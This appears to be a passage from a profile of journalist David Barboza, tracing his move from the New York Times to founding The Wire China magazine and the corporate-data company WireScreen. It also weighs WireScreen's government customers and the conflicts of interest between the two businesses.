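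### His view of the reporter's job

Barboza told ChinaFile that he sees himself as something like an educator. He sees his job as explaining how things work at a given moment, as fairly as he can, and not acting as an activist, politician or prosecutor. He said he has biases like everyone else and that reporters should keep theirs constantly in mind. He thinks he should probably write about something else if he feels too strongly about a subject. He rarely posts on social media because readers who see a reporter's opinions there have reason to doubt the reporter's articles. He was uneasy about giving interviews for much the same reason.

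When someone asked Barboza what a journalist could do to "activate change," he answered that he did not want the idea in his head at all. He said he would have found it "really troubling" if he had set out to bring down Wen Jiabao, and he called this way of thinking egotistical.

He admitted that not all his colleagues would agree, though he named none. His own newspaper's nomination letter, however, praised the work for exposing the weakness of China's whole political system. This does not refute him, because the paper could welcome that effect without having aimed at it. His advice to avoid subjects one feels strongly about is more doubtful. Strong feelings can distort a story, but they can also keep a reporter going through a year of company files, and editors and outside auditors can catch some of the distortion.

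He also criticized his own reporting. He said reporters too often approached stories about China's economy by asking whether there was a bubble or whether growth was up or down, and then calling two factory workers to see if they had lost their jobs. He wanted more reporting on science, health and culture, and new ways of explaining economics, citing the podcast *Planet Money* as a model.

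## Leaving the Times and building The Wire China

By the time he left Shanghai, Barboza had collected years of notes and documents, including the company records for the Wen articles. Reporters often throw such material away once a story runs. Barboza kept his despite the concerns of the Times's lawyers, he wrote in *A News Startup Focuses on Making a Business out of Reporting on China*, an essay for Nieman Reports. He hoped to build an archive for historians and investigative reporters.

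Barboza thought it was wasteful for a reporter taking over a subject to redo research that someone else had already done, when the contacts and interview notes from one story might lead to another. He also thought an archive could help pay for journalism if scholars and businesses would buy access to it. But notes are hard to sell because they contain so much that people told a reporter in confidence. The business he eventually built sells information drawn mostly from public records.

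### From Harvard to the launch

The Times encouraged Barboza to develop the idea, and he worked on it in the summer of 2016 as a visiting fellow at Harvard's Nieman Foundation for Journalism. He kept reporting on Chinese business for the paper from the United States. In December 2016 he wrote about Foxconn again in "How China Built 'iPhone City' With Billions in Perks for Apple's Partner," about the subsidies for the company's enormous plant in Zhengzhou.

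Barboza probably left the Times in December 2018, the date given in one listing of his career. He wrote in his essay that he left three years after the fellowship, which would be mid-2019. But he also wrote that he had covered China for 14 years, and 14 years from his arrival in November 2004 is late 2018. He probably rounded two and a half years up to three.

Barboza started the company with money from angel investors and a large part of his savings. Its magazine was first called DealPro. Talking Biz News reported that DealPro would be based in Boston, launch in mid-February and have three staff writers and 20 contributors. Gary Putka, a former Wall Street Journal and Bloomberg editor, was executive editor.

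The magazine came out in April 2020 instead, under the name The Wire. Barboza wrote in an email at the launch that he had "been waiting a long time for this moment." Gardiner Harris, a former Times White House correspondent, and Alex W. Palmer wrote the first story. According to Talking Biz News, the board included Lawrence Ingrassia, another former Times editor, and Jill Abramson, who had been the paper's executive editor when it published the Wen article.

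### The magazine

The Wire China comes out on Sunday evenings, New York time, 45 weeks a year. An issue has five or six articles, including a cover story of about 3,000 words, a news analysis, a long interview and a page of graphics called "The Big Picture." Most articles are for subscribers only. A subscription costs $25 a month or $249 a year and includes a daily list of English-language headlines on China's economy.

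The editors ask reporters to aim for at least 25 interviews before writing a cover story and to avoid anonymous sources where they can. They publish links and footnotes so readers can see where the information came from. Barboza had wanted a newsroom archive, and the magazine has an in-house library and archive where its journalists share documents and contacts.

The magazine covers China largely from outside the country. It had no reporters there in 2023, according to Scott's *A Rare Gem*, a profile for Hong Kong's press club. Its writers look at Chinese companies abroad, foreign companies in China and the deals between them. Working from outside China spares the staff the visa problems and police visits that Barboza had, but it also limits what they can find. A reporter in New York cannot, for example, visit a cemetery to confirm names, as Barboza did for some of the Wen relatives.

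Barboza told Scott he thought roughly 60 percent of subscribers came from the general American market. Universities, law firms and multinational companies also subscribe. China blocks the site, but he believed some people on the mainland still read it.

Several of the magazine's investigations have examined hidden ownership. Katrina Northrop spent about six months on a two-part article, published in December 2022, about how the Las Vegas casino owner Steve Wynn acquired land in Macau. Wynn's company had paid a little-known local firm $50 million to give up its claim to a site, and Northrop set out to identify his local partners.

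Another article was about Chinese billionaires who used South Dakota trusts to hide their money. The Hudson Institute, a Washington think tank, cited it in a 2021 report on foreign corruption. South Dakota has no public register of trust beneficiaries, so in this respect the Chinese company files Barboza used in 2011 were more open than American records.

In July 2020 The Wire China was the first to report a statement by the Tomorrow Group, the business empire of the billionaire Xiao Jianhua. Chinese regulators were taking over parts of the group, which used the statement to question their decision and their assessment of its risks. Censors later removed the statement in China.

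According to the magazine's description of itself, reproduced on the reseller Bharat Book's page *The Wire China*, Northrop won the 2023 Society of Publishers in Asia (SOPA) award for young journalists, and Grady McGregor's article "Sidelined" was a SOPA finalist for explanatory reporting in 2024. Wang Xiangwei, a former editor of the South China Morning Post, told Scott that the magazine was "a rare gem in this age of China reporting."

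### Barboza's part in the magazine

At the launch, Barboza was a founder and staff writer, Putka was executive editor and Chloe Fox was managing editor, although Barboza wrote in his essay that he was managing the magazine himself. The Wire China now lists him as co-founder, and other people edit it. The Wire Digital's *Conflict of Interest Statement* (2024) named Fox and Andrew Peaple, formerly of The Wall Street Journal, as the editors in charge. A later version replaced Fox with Tom Mitchell, formerly of the Financial Times. Both versions are dated June 10, 2024, but the second apparently went online around June 2025, so Mitchell probably took over between those dates.

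Barboza has conducted some of the magazine's long interviews, including the one with Desmond Shum. He also interviewed Kevin Rudd, the former Australian prime minister, about Xi Jinping's relationship with Vladimir Putin. In another interview, Cai Xia, a dissident who used to teach at the Communist Party's school for senior officials, told him that reformers in China cannot succeed without outside pressure.

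In April 2023 The Wire China and the Asia Society announced China Books Review, an online publication about books on China. It lists Barboza as co-publisher. Orville Schell, who directs the Asia Society's center on U.S.-China relations, had already written a long essay for The Wire China, "The Death of Engagement," in 2020. China Books Review covers subjects well beyond business. In October 2026 it published an essay on the novelist Eileen Chang and a review of a history of Chinese people in the American West.

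The Wire China, a magazine, regularly covers artificial intelligence. In October 2026 it published Eliot Chen's interview with Seth Center about what talks between the United States and China on AI could realistically achieve. Center, a former State Department official, led the first American talks with China on the subject.

### How WireScreen works

Barboza now appears to work mainly at WireScreen, where he is co-founder and chief executive. His co-founder, Lynn Zhang, is chief operating officer. She used to work in private equity and has spent more than a decade analyzing corporate data. Scott wrote that she largely drives the platform and called it the "core of the company."

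WireScreen collects the kind of registry files that Barboza ordered company by company in 2011. It combines them with other records, including stock exchange filings, patents, court cases, government purchasing notices and sanctions lists. To trace owners across these records, WireScreen uses the Unified Social Credit Code, an identification number that the Chinese government gives to each registered organization. A company keeps its number when it changes its name, so the constant name changes that slowed Barboza are less of a problem.

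A user searches for a company and opens its profile, which shows its key people, affiliates and investments. An interactive chart lets the user follow the chain of owners as far as the records go. Carahsoft's *WireScreen Solutions for the Public Sector*, a reseller's page, also describes automatic warnings about sanctions, forced labor and links to the military. For example, a supplier might look harmless while the company that owns its parent is on the Entity List, the U.S. government's list of foreign organizations that need special licenses to receive American goods.

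In July 2026 the company said it had data on more than 20 million Chinese businesses. On its website, WireScreen says that what once took months of investigation "can now be understood in seconds." That is plausible for following shareholdings from one file to the next. In the Wen case, such software could have led quickly from Ping An to a list of names, but showing that they belonged to the prime minister's relatives would have taken more work. The software also could not have found Shum's verbal agreements with Zhang Beili.

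WireScreen also tells customers what kinds of records it uses, but its website does not explain how it obtains the registry data. This matters because, as Barboza has said, the Chinese authorities restricted access to corporate records after his articles. Outsiders cannot easily judge how complete or current the data is.

### Investors and government customers

Sequoia Capital, a large Silicon Valley venture capital firm, invested in WireScreen in 2020. WireScreen also names Harpoon Ventures as an investor in a job listing on Torre. Sequoia's *WireScreen* page says the company's customers work in national security, law enforcement and trade compliance. WireScreen also sells to multinationals, universities and law firms, but its website now puts national security professionals first.

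The known government purchases of WireScreen are small. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which enforces export controls, paid $25,000 for a one-day evaluation in October 2024, according to *BIS Supply Chain Intelligence Vendor Analysis* by the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank. That is about the price of 100 annual subscriptions to the magazine. A reseller handled the sale and presumably kept some of the money. WireScreen's total was the smallest among the nine vendors that IAPS compared. Sayari, which also sells data on corporate ownership, had received about $1.7 million from the bureau.

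In 2025 the Pentagon announced that it intended to buy WireScreen licenses without competition for the Defense Innovation Unit, which helps the military adopt commercial technology. The Department of Defense's *WireScreen Software License Subscriptions* (2025) notice set an August 6 deadline for other companies to respond, but it does not show whether the purchase went ahead. In April 2026 the Federal Communications Commission, which regulates telecommunications, announced a contract for one WireScreen subscription for a year, with options for four more.

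The same month, WireScreen announced that it had become "Awardable" on a Pentagon marketplace for data and AI products. The status lets military offices buy the software more quickly, but it doesn't mean that any have bought it.

WireScreen added three former officials to its advisory board in July 2026. The first was David Helvey, a former acting assistant secretary of defense. A week later, WireScreen announced the appointment of Bryan Ware, who had run cybersecurity at the federal agency that protects critical infrastructure. It then appointed Wayne McCool, a former associate deputy director for analysis at the CIA.

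The company's website also lists David Shullman as an adviser and describes him as the current National Intelligence Officer for China, a senior post in American intelligence. The website introduces the board as "three leaders" but lists four people, and the company did not mention Shullman when it announced McCool's appointment, so it is unclear when he joined or whether he is still an adviser. If he is, the company has a closer tie to the government than it has through its retired officials.

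### Whether the newsroom is independent

WireScreen helps fund the magazine, according to Scott. The Wire China therefore depends partly on a business that helps American agencies investigate Chinese companies, while its reporters cover those companies and the American policies that affect them.

The Wire Digital says the two divisions have separate employees and management. It says the magazine's journalists do not know who WireScreen's customers are or how they use the service, WireScreen's employees have no influence over coverage, and the journalists may report on the company's owners and investors. That last promise matters in Sequoia's case because the firm had a Chinese affiliate until the two agreed to separate in 2023, and American investment in Chinese startups is a natural subject for the magazine.

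These are sensible rules against customers or salespeople pressuring editors, but they are the company's own account of how it works. Journalists can also learn who some of the customers are from government contract notices. Barboza's position in this arrangement is awkward because he co-founded both divisions, runs one and has conducted interviews for the other. He may well stay out of coverage decisions, but the statement does not discuss his role.

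The Wire China's newsroom could also have a conflict of interest without anyone giving it orders, because tighter trade restrictions benefit its sister business, WireScreen. In 2025, the Commerce Department issued a rule extending export restrictions to companies at least half owned by companies already on its lists. IAPS estimates that the rule affects more than 20,000 Chinese entities, and exporters need ownership data to identify them. Articles in favor of such rules would help WireScreen even if the reporters sincerely believed in the rules.

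This kind of arrangement isn't unusual, though. Bloomberg has long run a newsroom alongside a data business, and the export control bureau had spent about $417,000 with Bloomberg, nearly 17 times what it paid for WireScreen. But Bloomberg sells mainly to the financial industry, while WireScreen deliberately serves security agencies. Carahsoft's *The Risk Intelligence Platform for Government Agencies* lists counterintelligence investigations among WireScreen's uses. There is no public evidence that a customer or investor has changed an article, and the arrangement seems to have attracted little published criticism.

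The greater risk may be to the magazine's sources. Barboza's original idea was to turn reporters' material into something he could sell, and WireScreen has used research by the magazine's journalists. If that research included interview notes, someone in China who spoke to a reporter could end up in a database that American investigators search. This probably isn't happening, because WireScreen says it can trace every connection in its data to a document and lists only official and public records as its sources. But the company's statement has no rule about what reporters may pass to WireScreen, so a source has to ask the reporter whether an interview will stay with the magazine.
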